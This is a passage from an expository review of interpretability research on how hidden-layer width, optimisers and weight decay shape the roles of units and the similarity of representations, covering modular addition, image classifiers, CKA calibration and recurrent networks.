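The margin is the right answer's smallest lead over the best wrong answer across all pairs of inputs. Making all the weights larger could increase it, so the theory compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. A unit's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the network's size is the cube root of the sum of its units' cubed sizes. If training penalises the network's size very lightly, the best solution's margin approaches the largest possible.

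Morwani and colleagues proved that, for a prime p greater than 2 and a network with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, each active unit in every maximum-margin solution has a single frequency, shared by its incoming and outgoing weights. They also proved that every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit of each such solution. This minimum width is 24 units for p = 7, 280 for p = 71 and 448 for p = 113.

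The required width comes from a construction in the proof. Written out in full, cos(w(a + b − c)) is a sum of four products, such as cos(wa)·cos(wb)·cos(wc). Two squaring units can compute each product, because

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

That makes eight units for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) in total. This many units is enough for the proof, but the theorem doesn't show that a narrower network must behave differently.

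Each unit has one frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce how much it adds to the right answer's average lead over the wrong ones. For each frequency, the amount added is proportional to the product of three strengths, one for each of the unit's lists of weights. Dividing the unit's squared weights equally between two frequencies reduces every strength by a factor of √2, so each product falls to 0.35 of the single-frequency value. The two products therefore add up to only 0.71 of that value.

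The network uses every frequency because the margin depends on the wrong answer with the highest score. Suppose p = 7 and we divide a fixed total strength equally among the frequencies used.

| Frequencies used | Right answer's score | Best wrong answer's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

A network that uses all three frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score. The proof shows that a maximum-margin network must have this property, and that a network missing any of the frequencies can't have it.

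The prediction depends on how training penalises large weights. In this network, doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies both its effect on the output and its penalty, which is a sum of cubes, by eight. The penalty therefore gives no advantage to a few large units over many small ones. Ordinary weight decay uses squares, so one unit of size 2 would incur the same penalty as four units of size 1 but have twice their combined effect. That would favour a small number of large units, so changing only the penalty could change how many units the network uses.

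Morwani and colleagues tested the theory by training networks with 500 hidden units and p = 71. With squaring units and the matching penalty, the network approached the predicted margin, nearly every unit had a single frequency, and each of the 35 frequencies appeared in roughly the same number of units. A network with ReLUs and ordinary weight decay gave similar results, though its units were less concentrated on single frequencies. Doubling a ReLU unit's weights multiplies both its effect on the output and its weight decay penalty by four, so ordinary weight decay is the matching penalty for ReLUs and favors neither large nor small units.

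This is one of the few cases in which someone could predict the mix of unit roles before training. The theory doesn't predict which unit will learn which frequency, and it doesn't apply to every network with enough units. The main transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 hidden units, more than the 448 in the theorem, but used only five of the 56 frequencies. It also had attention and a different activation function, and it was trained on only 30 per cent of the pairs, whereas the theorem assumes training on all of them.

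The paper also describes a network that solves the task as a lookup table, with two hidden units for each pair of inputs. This solution has a smaller margin, so the theory predicts that training will avoid it. With p = 71, it would need 10,082 hidden units, but the experiment used 500, so testing that part of the prediction would require a wider network.

### How many units stay in use

Two networks that use the same algorithm can divide the computation differently among their hidden units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied how this division depends on the learning rule, the procedure that calculates an error signal for each unit and uses it to change the weights. Most of their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and learned addition with p = 31.

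To measure how widely the work is spread, the researchers took the size a_j of each hidden unit's outgoing weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The effective number of units is

(Σ_j a_j)² / Σ_j a_j²

Four units with outgoing weights of equal size give an effective number of 4. If three of them have no outgoing weight, the effective number is 1. If the weights have sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1, it is 3.6. Dividing the effective number by the layer's width gives the share of the layer in use.

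The reference networks used back-propagation with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. Their first hidden layer had an effective number of 154 units on average, or 60 per cent of its 256 units. The researchers then modified the rule so that the gradient for each unit's incoming weights had the same size as every other unit's but kept its direction. With the same starting weights and data, this change raised the effective number to 254. Accuracy on new pairs fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

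The gap grew with width.

| Width | Effective number, reference rule | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 154 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 0.162 |

With the modified rule, a layer of 2,048 units had an effective number of 2,046. Under the reference rule, making the layer 64 times as wide increased the effective number only about 11 times, so the network used more units as the layer widened but did not use them all equally.

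Sanger's inverse relation between responsibility and the number of hidden units can hold for individual units only if a network keeps nearly all of its units in use as it grows. Networks did this under the modified rule but not under the reference rule, although both rules used gradients from back-propagation. So the number of hidden units and the use of back-propagation are not enough to predict each unit's share of the responsibility.

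The figures in the table are averages over three seeds, too few to establish the exact shape of the relationship or to reveal rare exceptions. But the difference between 332 and 2,046 is so large that a few more seeds probably wouldn't remove it, and Sager and colleagues report that the effective number varied little between seeds.

A larger concern is that the measure uses only outgoing weights, which Sanger considered misleading on their own. Sager and colleagues checked this at width 256 with eight seeds. The modified rule raised the share from 0.34 to 0.81 when they multiplied each unit's outgoing weights by its average activity, and from 0.42 to 0.80 when they used the effect of removing each unit. Outgoing weights alone therefore overstate how evenly the networks spread the work across units, but the difference between the two rules remains large.

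### Why some units fall out of use

The explanation involves weight decay. In the reference rule, training adds a decay term to each gradient, and Adam then scales the result to a fairly standard step size. If the decay term is 0.01, it makes up about 1 per cent of the total for a unit whose gradient is 1, but half for a unit whose gradient is 0.01. Units that receive weak error signals therefore shrink, while those that receive strong ones survive.

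Sager and colleagues tested this by separating the size of the gradient from its ratio to the decay term. When they adjusted only each unit's decay, 99 per cent of the layer stayed in use. When they made the gradients equal but preserved each unit's original ratio, 57 per cent stayed in use, about the same as under the reference rule. This is good evidence that the ratio matters, not just the gradient's size.

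The result also depends on how the method groups units. Rescaling the gradients so that each group of eight or more units had the same average left the share near 0.60. Groups of four raised it to 0.70 and pairs to 0.75. Seven other standard methods of turning gradients into weight changes, all with the same kind of weight decay, gave shares between 0.47 and 0.61. An eighth, Nero, which adjusts each unit separately and doesn't use weight decay, gave a share of 0.99.

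Concentration is thus less likely in networks that use other forms of weight decay. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24 per cent of the hidden units were nearly unused under Adam with the reference form of decay, compared with only 0.9 per cent under AdamW, a widely used variant that applies the decay separately from the gradient. Predicting how many units a network uses would therefore require knowing which form of weight decay it was trained with.

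The reference networks became concentrated during the delay before generalisation. Almost the whole layer was in use when they first fitted the training pairs, but the share in use had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time they answered 95 per cent of new pairs correctly. Switching a trained network to the modified rule reversed the process. The share rose above 0.95 within 300 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed above 98 per cent.

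Sager and colleagues report that networks trained with either rule used the same rotation algorithm, and that their checks ruled out the pizza algorithm. These networks had no attention, so a lack of attention doesn't always lead to the pizza algorithm. One possible reason is that these networks had separate weights for a and b, whereas constant attention made Zhong and colleagues' network average the two numbers first.

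Although the algorithm was the same, the difference in what the units did had practical effects. Networks that used nearly all their units withstood random deletions better. The reference networks were easier to trim, because they still answered more than 90 per cent of new pairs correctly after losing the 62 per cent of units with the smallest outgoing weights, compared with 20 per cent for the others. As in Burkitt's experiments, the size of a trimmed network therefore depends on more than the task.

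The reference networks also learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes instead of 1,540. Removing their nearly unused units beforehand did not affect addition, but learning subtraction then took 1,204 passes. So units that do almost nothing for one task can affect how quickly a network learns the next.

### Is there one abstract algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4.

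A prime p has no divisors between 1 and p that would give such remainders exactly, but frequencies can give them approximately. McCracken and colleagues examined one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, with p = 59, and found a group of hidden units with frequency 15. Their wave repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The group narrows the answer to numbers about 4 apart, and groups with other frequencies narrow it further until one answer stands out.

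The same pattern appeared in a clock network. After the numbers were reordered to remove the effect of the frequency, the pizza network's units also looked almost identical to those of a simpler network.

The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer fit this description too. At frequency 14 with p = 113, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, so this frequency alone leaves several candidates spaced about 8 apart. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, which rules it out.

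The shared description excludes some possible solutions, such as a lookup table with separate units for each pair of inputs or a network that has only memorised its training pairs, because neither narrows the answer down in this way. The claim that the description is universal can therefore be tested on new networks, whose hidden units should form groups with different frequencies, each supplying part of the answer. The networks that Zhong and colleagues found without circles would be a harder test.

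But the shared description leaves out how each group calculates its part of the answer. The clock multiplies, while the pizza averages and takes absolute values. This difference affects which pairs a network gets wrong when it has only one circle left. Whether the two count as the same strategy therefore depends on what someone wants to explain or predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to explain why a network uses several frequencies, but predicting its errors after damage requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

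## Image classifiers of different widths

Nobody can yet write down the algorithm an image classifier learns, as researchers have done for networks trained on modular addition, so studies of width in image classifiers have mostly compared representations. Researchers can't match units one to one between layers of different widths, so Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing which inputs each network represents similarly. Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), became a standard tool, but later research found that a layer's width can inflate the score.

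### Comparing layers with different numbers of units

CKA first shifts each unit's activities so that they average zero over the inputs. For every two inputs i and j, it then adds up the products of their activities, unit by unit, as Saxe and colleagues did for linear networks. The result is a table of similarities for each network, K and L, whose size depends only on the number of inputs. The score is

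CKA = Σ K_ij · L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. It is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Suppose network A has one hidden unit, with activities of 0, 0 and 3 for pictures of a cat, a dog and a car. Network B has the same unit and a second one that distinguishes the cat from the dog, with activities of 1, −1 and 0. After centring, the patterns in A are −1, −1 and 2, and those in B are (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 0).

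| Inputs compared | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with itself | 1 | 2 |
| Dog with itself | 1 | 2 |
| Car with itself | 4 | 4 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | −2 | −2 |
| Dog and car | −2 | −2 |

The last three rows count twice, because each pair occurs in both orders. The products add up to 36 and the squares to 36 and 40, so CKA is 36/√(36 × 40) = 0.95.

Reordering the units, flipping their signs or multiplying all the activities by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. Rotating the representation also leaves CKA unchanged, for example when B's two units are replaced with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. CKA therefore compares representations but doesn't show what each unit does.

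Stretching a single unit does change the score. If the activities of B's second unit were 3, −3 and 0, CKA with A would fall to 0.32, even though the next layer could compensate by giving that unit a third of the weight. Some older measures ignore such stretching, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores it gives the same score to all layers with at least as many units as inputs, provided their patterns are linearly independent. Those measures therefore can't distinguish one very wide layer from another unless researchers use very many inputs.

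### A block of layers peculiar to each network

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used CKA to study ResNets of many sizes. They trained most of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The deep networks had the standard width and 32, 44, 56, 110 or 164 layers. For CIFAR-100, they also trained two deeper networks. The wide networks had 14, 20, 26 or 38 layers and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 times the standard number of channels. They trained each configuration with 10 seeds to compare representations and 200 to compare predictions. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they widened or deepened one part of a ResNet-50 and used 100 seeds to compare predictions.

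Within each network, the researchers compared every layer's representations with those of every other layer. As the networks became wider or deeper, a long stretch of layers with nearly identical representations appeared, mostly in the last two thirds of the network. This block structure, as they called it, appeared in every training run of the large networks, though its size and position varied with the random seed.

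Narrower networks also developed a block when the researchers reduced the amount of training data. A block is therefore a sign that the network is large relative to its training data, not just that it has many units.

Inside the block, a single principal component accounted for most of the variation in activity, and successive layers preserved it. Removing this component from the representations nearly eliminated the block. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activity barely improved from one layer of the block to the next. Deleting some of these layers from the middle part of the network had little effect on the network's accuracy, so a wide network can have spare layers as well as spare units.

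Networks without a block had similar representations in corresponding layers, even when their seeds differed. Wide and deep networks without a block were also similar to each other in layers at the same relative depth. In networks with a block, layers outside it still showed some similarity across seeds, but those inside it were highly dissimilar. Someone who found a block in one large network could therefore expect to find one in another trained in the same way, but couldn't assume that the layers inside it represented the same thing.

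### A few images produce the block

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the main component to a small group of images. Most images had small scores on it, but a few had scores orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different seed.

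The researchers tested this explanation with solid-colour images. Solid blue strongly activated the hidden layers of the first network but solid white did not, and the reverse was true of the second network. When they excluded the most dominant 10 per cent of images from the analysis, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, excluding 1 per cent was enough.

A rough calculation shows how so few images can determine the score. Suppose 990 of 1,000 images produce hidden patterns of length 1, spread evenly over ten directions, and the other ten all produce a pattern of length 50 in an eleventh direction. Those ten images account for about 96 per cent of the total variation. If ten different images dominate in a second network, CKA between the two networks is below 0.001, even if they represent the remaining 980 images identically.

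Networks trained from two seeds can therefore have a low CKA score even if they match closely on most images. The large activities are a real property of the trained networks, but CKA weights them so heavily that the networks can look more different than they are for most purposes.

The block also depends on the training procedure. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced it, and penalising the dominant component eliminated it without making the networks generalise worse. Nguyen and colleagues also found that starting from a network already trained on other data could reduce the block and make representations more consistent across training runs. The block formed early in training, but the images that dominated it kept changing, so analysing the same network at two different times could give different results.

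### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

In the 2020 experiments, widening a 14-layer network tenfold from the standard width raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0 to 96.0 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also compared two groups of 200 networks with nearly equal accuracy, to separate which images the networks misclassified from how many. Networks with 14 layers of twice the standard width averaged 94.08 per cent, and those with 62 layers of standard width averaged 94.09 per cent.

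But the two groups tended to misclassify different images. For each image, the researchers calculated the share of 100 networks of each architecture that classified it correctly. These shares differed much more between the two architectures than between two sets of 100 networks with the same architecture.

The wide and deep ImageNet networks also had nearly equal accuracy, at 77.97 and 78.00 per cent respectively. Their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, whereas chance alone would produce about 50 such differences at the threshold the researchers used. The differences were small, however, as these groups of classes show.

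| Classes | Wide networks (%) | Deep networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations (68) | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Consumer goods (62) | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Dogs (118) | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Differences between classes accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in how the two architectures performed on individual images, so knowing an image's class wouldn't help much in predicting which architecture would do better on it. The results show that architecture affects behaviour as well as representation, but they can't isolate the effect of width because the comparison was between extra width and extra depth.

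### More information in wide hidden layers

In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained networks with either 20 or 2,048 units in the last hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. Both widths reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. The researchers then placed the layer's activation patterns on a two-dimensional map and, for each part of the map, generated images that would activate the layer in the average direction of the patterns there.

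Both networks separated the ten digits, but the wide one also separated different ways of writing the same digit. Its map had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a bar across the stem. When the researchers trained the networks on copies of digits shifted sideways by each of the 28 possible distances, the wide network's map also showed how far each digit had moved. The narrow network's map showed none of this clearly, though the network was nearly as accurate, at 96.0 per cent compared with 96.8 for the wide one.

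Individual units, however, were harder to interpret in the wide networks. The images that most activated a single unit looked less like digits, and the researchers found no small group of units that behaved like those in the narrow network. They concluded that each unit carries a smaller share of the information as the layer grows. This resembles Sanger's claim about responsibility, but it concerns information about the input rather than contributions to the output.

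A map can exaggerate some differences and hide others, so the researchers also tested whether the extra information was useful. They trained networks to determine how far a digit had moved, froze the hidden layers, and trained a new output layer to recognise the digit itself. Width hardly affected accuracy on the original task, but wider networks were substantially more accurate on the new one. The pattern was the same for networks that had learned to sort photographs into three broad classes and were then given a new output layer for the narrower classes within each.

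Part of the improvement can be explained by the size of the digit images. Each had 784 pixels, so a layer with fewer units could lose information. Accuracy rose quickly up to a width of 784, where it matched that of a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels, and more slowly after that. The slower improvement is better evidence that the hidden layers had learned useful features. But the narrow networks were also deeper, with up to 20 hidden layers compared with one in the widest, because the researchers kept the total number of weights roughly constant. A wider layer also gives the new output units more weights to adjust, which could help even if the hidden units were random.

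The experiments still show that two equally accurate networks can retain different amounts of information about the input. Linear networks can differ in this way even when they compute exactly the same function. An analyst who finds that a wide hidden layer encodes a digit's position therefore can't conclude that the network uses the position to recognise the digit.

### The claim that larger models converge

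The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, and researchers have since compared large models trained on different kinds of data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations become more alike as models grow, even between image models and text models. If this is right, studying one large model could reveal something about many others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity.

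One problem is width. In a very wide layer of random activities, each input has a large similarity with itself and relatively little with any other. Two unrelated layers of this kind therefore produce nearly the same table of similarities, and CKA is close to 1. For layers of d independent random units and n inputs, the expected score is approximately

d/(n + d)

| Units in each layer | Approximate CKA between unrelated layers, with 1,024 inputs |
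|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

The units in real networks are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller than this, but it still grows with width. The inflation also affects layers that are partly alike. Gröger and colleagues proved, in a simple model of two such layers, that if the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the layers become wider, however weak their true similarity.

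Deeper models are also more likely to get a high score by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest score rose as the number of layers in each model increased from 2 to 128.

### How calibration works

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the inputs. Suppose an image model processes 1,024 pictures and a language model processes their captions. The researchers pair the pictures with the wrong captions at random, calculate the similarity, and repeat this hundreds of times. They then take a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

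(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the score with the correct pairing. If s is below τ, the calibrated score is zero.

For example, a wide pair of layers with a score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.75 has a calibrated score of 0.20. A narrow pair with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of 0.50. Calibration can therefore reverse the ranking. To correct for depth, the researchers apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest score, so that the threshold comes from the same search as the reported result.

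They used this method on 204 pairs of image and language models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's performance ranking.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA with a correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
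| Shared neighbours, 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last two rows give a different measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, the researchers listed the 10 or 100 other inputs with the most similar hidden patterns in each model, then calculated how much the two models' lists overlapped. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated models of any width would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours, so calibration makes little difference.

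Gröger and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but that the apparent convergence of their overall geometry largely disappears after calibration. They also found no calibrated agreement when they used a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between close neighbours. The same contrast between CKA and shared neighbours appeared when they compared video models with language models.

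The conclusion about overall geometry is a little stronger than the figures for ordinary CKA support, since a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. The result also depends on the choice of models. On a subset of 48 pairs, a measure mathematically identical to linear CKA on centred data fell from 0.92 to 0.31. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance, so the dispute is only about whether similarity increases as models improve.

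### Separating the networks from the measure

Before calibration, a model's ranking was associated with 74 per cent of the variation in linear CKA, measured by the squared correlation. This fell to 20 per cent after calibration, so width and depth bias could account for most of the original trend. For the ten nearest neighbours, the share only fell from 72 to 71 per cent. This is good evidence that something about the models themselves changes with scale, but they also differed in depth, training data and performance, so we can't attribute the change to width alone.

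The same bias can't explain the block structure. In both papers, Nguyen and colleagues used a corrected version of CKA that leaves out each input's similarity with itself, the main source of the inflation. They also compared individual layers and didn't report only the highest score. Most importantly, the bias makes unrelated wide layers look alike. They found that wide networks with different seeds looked different from each other, which the dominant images explain better.

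Earlier reports that wider networks learn more similar representations need more caution. Kornblith and colleagues based this claim on the uncorrected form of CKA, which gives higher scores by chance in wider networks. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, found a similar trend in networks with four hidden layers of 8 to 192 units. Agreement between networks trained from different seeds generally increased with width, while the number of independent directions in each layer levelled off. Magill and colleagues didn't calibrate their measure, but it first discards directions with little variation, which Gröger and colleagues found makes it less sensitive to width.

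The agreement that Vyas and colleagues found between wide networks is harder to dismiss, because it included the networks' outputs as well as their hidden layers. Very different training conditions may explain its apparent conflict with the block structure. Vyas and colleagues found the closest agreement when networks saw mostly new data, while Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs for 300 passes through the same images. Reducing the data also produced blocks in narrower networks, so repeated training on a small data set could be why extra width made the representations in Nguyen and colleagues' networks vary more from one seed to another.

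## Recurrent networks trained many times on the same task

Variation between seeds is a practical problem for neuroscientists, who often train a network on a task that animals can do and treat the network as a hypothesis about how brains do the task. If another seed produces a network that works differently, the first network is only one of several hypotheses. Researchers use the term "degeneracy" for the variety of solutions found by training the same network repeatedly on the same task.

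Most of this work uses recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back to themselves and each other. Their activity at one time step therefore depends on their activity at the step before:

h_t = tanh(W_h·h_(t−1) + W_x·x_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of hidden activities at step t, x_t is the input, and W_h and W_x are the recurrent and input weights. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden activities. Back-propagation through time trains this network by treating each time step as another layer with the same weights.

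*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* describes networks trained to reproduce muscle activity at eight movement speeds. Each network had 50 hidden units, roughly the number of neurons recorded in each monkey. Matching the recordings is a sensible reason to choose that width, but the choice could also affect how much the networks vary.

### How a network stores one bit

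Suppose a single hidden unit has to remember whether its last non-zero input was +1 or −1. Its activity follows

h_t = tanh(w·h_(t−1) + 3x_t)

where w is the weight from the unit to itself. The table shows what happens if the activity is 0.96 and no further input arrives.

| Recurrent weight w | Next three activities | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | −0.96, 0 and 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.45, 0.22, 0.11 | 0 |
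| −2 | −0.96, 0.96, −0.96 | 0 |

A fixed point is a state that the network stays in while its input is constant. With w = 2, each step shrinks a small deviation from 0.96 or −0.96 to about 17 per cent of its size, so these two fixed points are stable. A small deviation from zero doubles, so the fixed point at zero is unstable. The unit therefore settles at 0.96 or −0.96, which stores the bit. An input of +1 moves it from −0.96 to about 0.8, and it reaches 0.96 within a few more steps.

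If we now add a spare unit with w = −2, no connection to the first unit and no weight to the output, it ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96 unless it starts at exactly zero. The two-unit network has no stable fixed points, although it still stores the bit in the same way. Fixed points can therefore be misleading about a network's strategy when some of its activity doesn't affect its output.

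In larger networks, researchers find fixed points numerically. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to search for hidden states that change as little as possible in one step and then calculate whether small deviations from them grow or shrink.

### Shared fixed points, different geometry

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, one for each combination of four recurrent architectures, two hidden functions (tanh and ReLU), three widths (64, 128 and 256 units), four strengths of weight penalty and 30 seeds.

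In one task, the networks had to store three bits, which have eight possible combinations. A typical network had eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube, with unstable ones between them that directed activity from one corner to another. To compare networks, the researchers started each one 100 times near every fixed point and recorded which fixed point its activity moved to. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures.

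The geometry of the hidden activity varied much more. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured it with SVCCA, which discards directions in which activity varies little and then finds the weighted sums of two networks' activities that correlate best. On all three tasks, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In one comparison, a trained tanh network was more similar to untrained networks than to a ReLU network trained on the same task.

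These results give more support to generalisations about how networks store the bits than to generalisations about the distances between their hidden patterns. However, the method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. These were less than 10 per cent of the networks, but they were the ones most likely to differ from the rest. On another task, adding up one of two noisy inputs, the arrangement of fixed points still differed somewhat between tanh and ReLU networks.

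### The same training performance, different answers elsewhere

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found more variety by using different tasks and testing networks outside the range of their training. They began with a network of two units and four weights, whose activity started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Over 10,000 random starts, the activity settled near the target in some networks, circled past it repeatedly in others, and passed it once and faded to zero in others. As with XOR, even a tiny network can learn more than one solution.

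Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 hidden units, on each of three larger tasks. In one task, a network received two pulses and had to produce a third after the same interval. The training intervals ranged from 20 to 50 steps.

Two networks that had learned the training task equally well used different strategies. One followed a single path through its hidden states towards the output pulse, and the second input pulse moved it back to an earlier point on the path. When that pulse came later than in training, the network produced its output before the pulse arrived. The other network timed the two intervals on separate paths, and its activity kept circling when the second pulse was late.

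Of the 400 ordinary recurrent networks trained on this task, 93 per cent learned one of four types of solution, and activity during ordinary trials partly predicted a network's type. An analyst could therefore learn which types were common by studying several networks, whereas a single network would show only one. The solutions also depended on architecture, since the most common type in the GRU, a gated architecture, never appeared among the 400 ordinary networks.

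Turner and colleagues suggest that their tasks allowed more variety because the output mattered only near the end of a trial, whereas Maheswaranathan's tasks required a correct output throughout. Consistent with this, networks they trained to add up one of two noisy inputs differed only in degree. They left the effect of network size for later work.

### A study of 3,400 networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined network size and three other factors. They trained networks on four tasks, which were storing bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a given frequency, and tracking position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks from different seeds in each of 68 conditions, 3,400 in all. They stopped training each network soon after it reached a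 fixed level of error for its task, so that differences in performance wouldn't be mistaken for differences in solution.

The researchers measured degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (in the comparison task, only the delay) and took the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors. This measure can miss differences, because two networks may have the same error but give different wrong answers. It also falls if all the networks' errors shrink by the same proportion.

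Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) was used to compare the networks' dynamics. It fits a table of numbers, A, that predicts each network's next hidden activity from its recent activity, then measures the difference that remains between two networks' tables after the best rotation or reflection. Activity that stays constant has A = 1 and activity that flips sign at every step has A = −1, and no rotation or reflection can remove that difference. If two networks store a bit in the same way but in different units, a rotation or reflection makes their tables match.

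Dynamical degeneracy was the average distance over all pairs of networks. Distances between two samples of activity from the same network were about ten times smaller than those between networks, so most of the measured difference wasn't noise.

To compare weights, they reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other's recurrent weights as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. This doesn't account for sign flips, which, like reordering, leave a tanh network's function unchanged. In a network of two units with weights of 0.5 between them, flipping the sign of one unit changes those weights to −0.5, so the measured difference between the two equivalent versions is not zero.

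The main results were as follows.

| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| More hidden units | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Stronger penalties on the recurrent weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

### Task difficulty and training

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding more inputs and outputs. In the comparison task, they also lengthened the delay or required the network to output the size of the difference between the pulses. All these changes made the networks' dynamics more alike. This supports Cao and Yamins's Contravariance Principle, which holds that fewer models can solve a harder task.

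The weights varied more between networks trained on harder tasks, probably because these tasks moved the networks further from their random initial weights. To test this, the researchers changed the strength of feature learning but kept the task the same. Stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights more varied.

It also made behaviour on longer trials more varied. On three of the tasks, average error on these trials rose too, so the networks may have fitted the training trials too closely. So two networks with similar dynamics during training can still respond differently to new conditions.

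The penalties favoured either zero weights or a low-rank recurrent weight matrix, and both kinds reduced variety among the networks at all three levels. Chauvin's penalties had earlier reduced the number of active hidden units in speech networks. Huang and colleagues showed that such penalties also make independently trained networks more alike.

### What the result about width depends on

The main comparison used networks with 64, 128 and 256 hidden units. Adding units without other changes can make training lazier, which tends to increase variety in the dynamics. Huang and colleagues therefore used the maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the starting weights, the output and the learning rate to the number of units. Vyas and colleagues had used the same scaling to preserve feature learning as width grows.

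They checked this control by measuring how much each network's neural tangent kernel changed during training. The change was nearly the same at every width except in the comparison task, where wider networks were slightly lazier. Their dynamics still became more alike, so laziness can't explain the increased similarity. The same trend in dynamics and weights appeared in a further test on the three-bit task, which used 12 widths between 32 and 512.

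Without the special scaling, wider networks still varied less in dynamics and weights on most tasks. The exception was the task of storing bits, where the widest networks trained more lazily and their dynamics became more varied. Someone who tested only that task with ordinary scaling could reach the opposite conclusion about width.

The result for weights needs more caution. To compare networks of different sizes, the researchers divided the distance between two tables of recurrent weights by the number of weights, which is n² for n hidden units. With the starting weights of their ordinary networks, the distance between two unrelated tables grows only as √n, so the divided distance is about eight times smaller at 256 units than at 64, before any training. With the special scaling, it shrinks at least twofold. Part of the reported fall in weight variety could therefore come from the measure.

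The agreement also doesn't extend to every way of comparing hidden activity. Using SVCCA, Huang and colleagues found that the variety of representations did not consistently follow the variety of dynamics. They argue that SVCCA treats each moment separately and so misses how one state leads to the next. That is a good reason to prefer DSA for questions about strategy, but the SVCCA result also means that a wide network's representation may not generalise to other seeds even if its dynamics do.

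### Solutions that exist and solutions that training reaches

Spare hidden units increase the number of possible solutions, but they don't necessarily make the trained networks more varied, because training may reach only a small group of similar solutions. In the simple linear networks discussed earlier, for example, three hidden units allow any amount of unused activity, but training from small weights leaves almost none.

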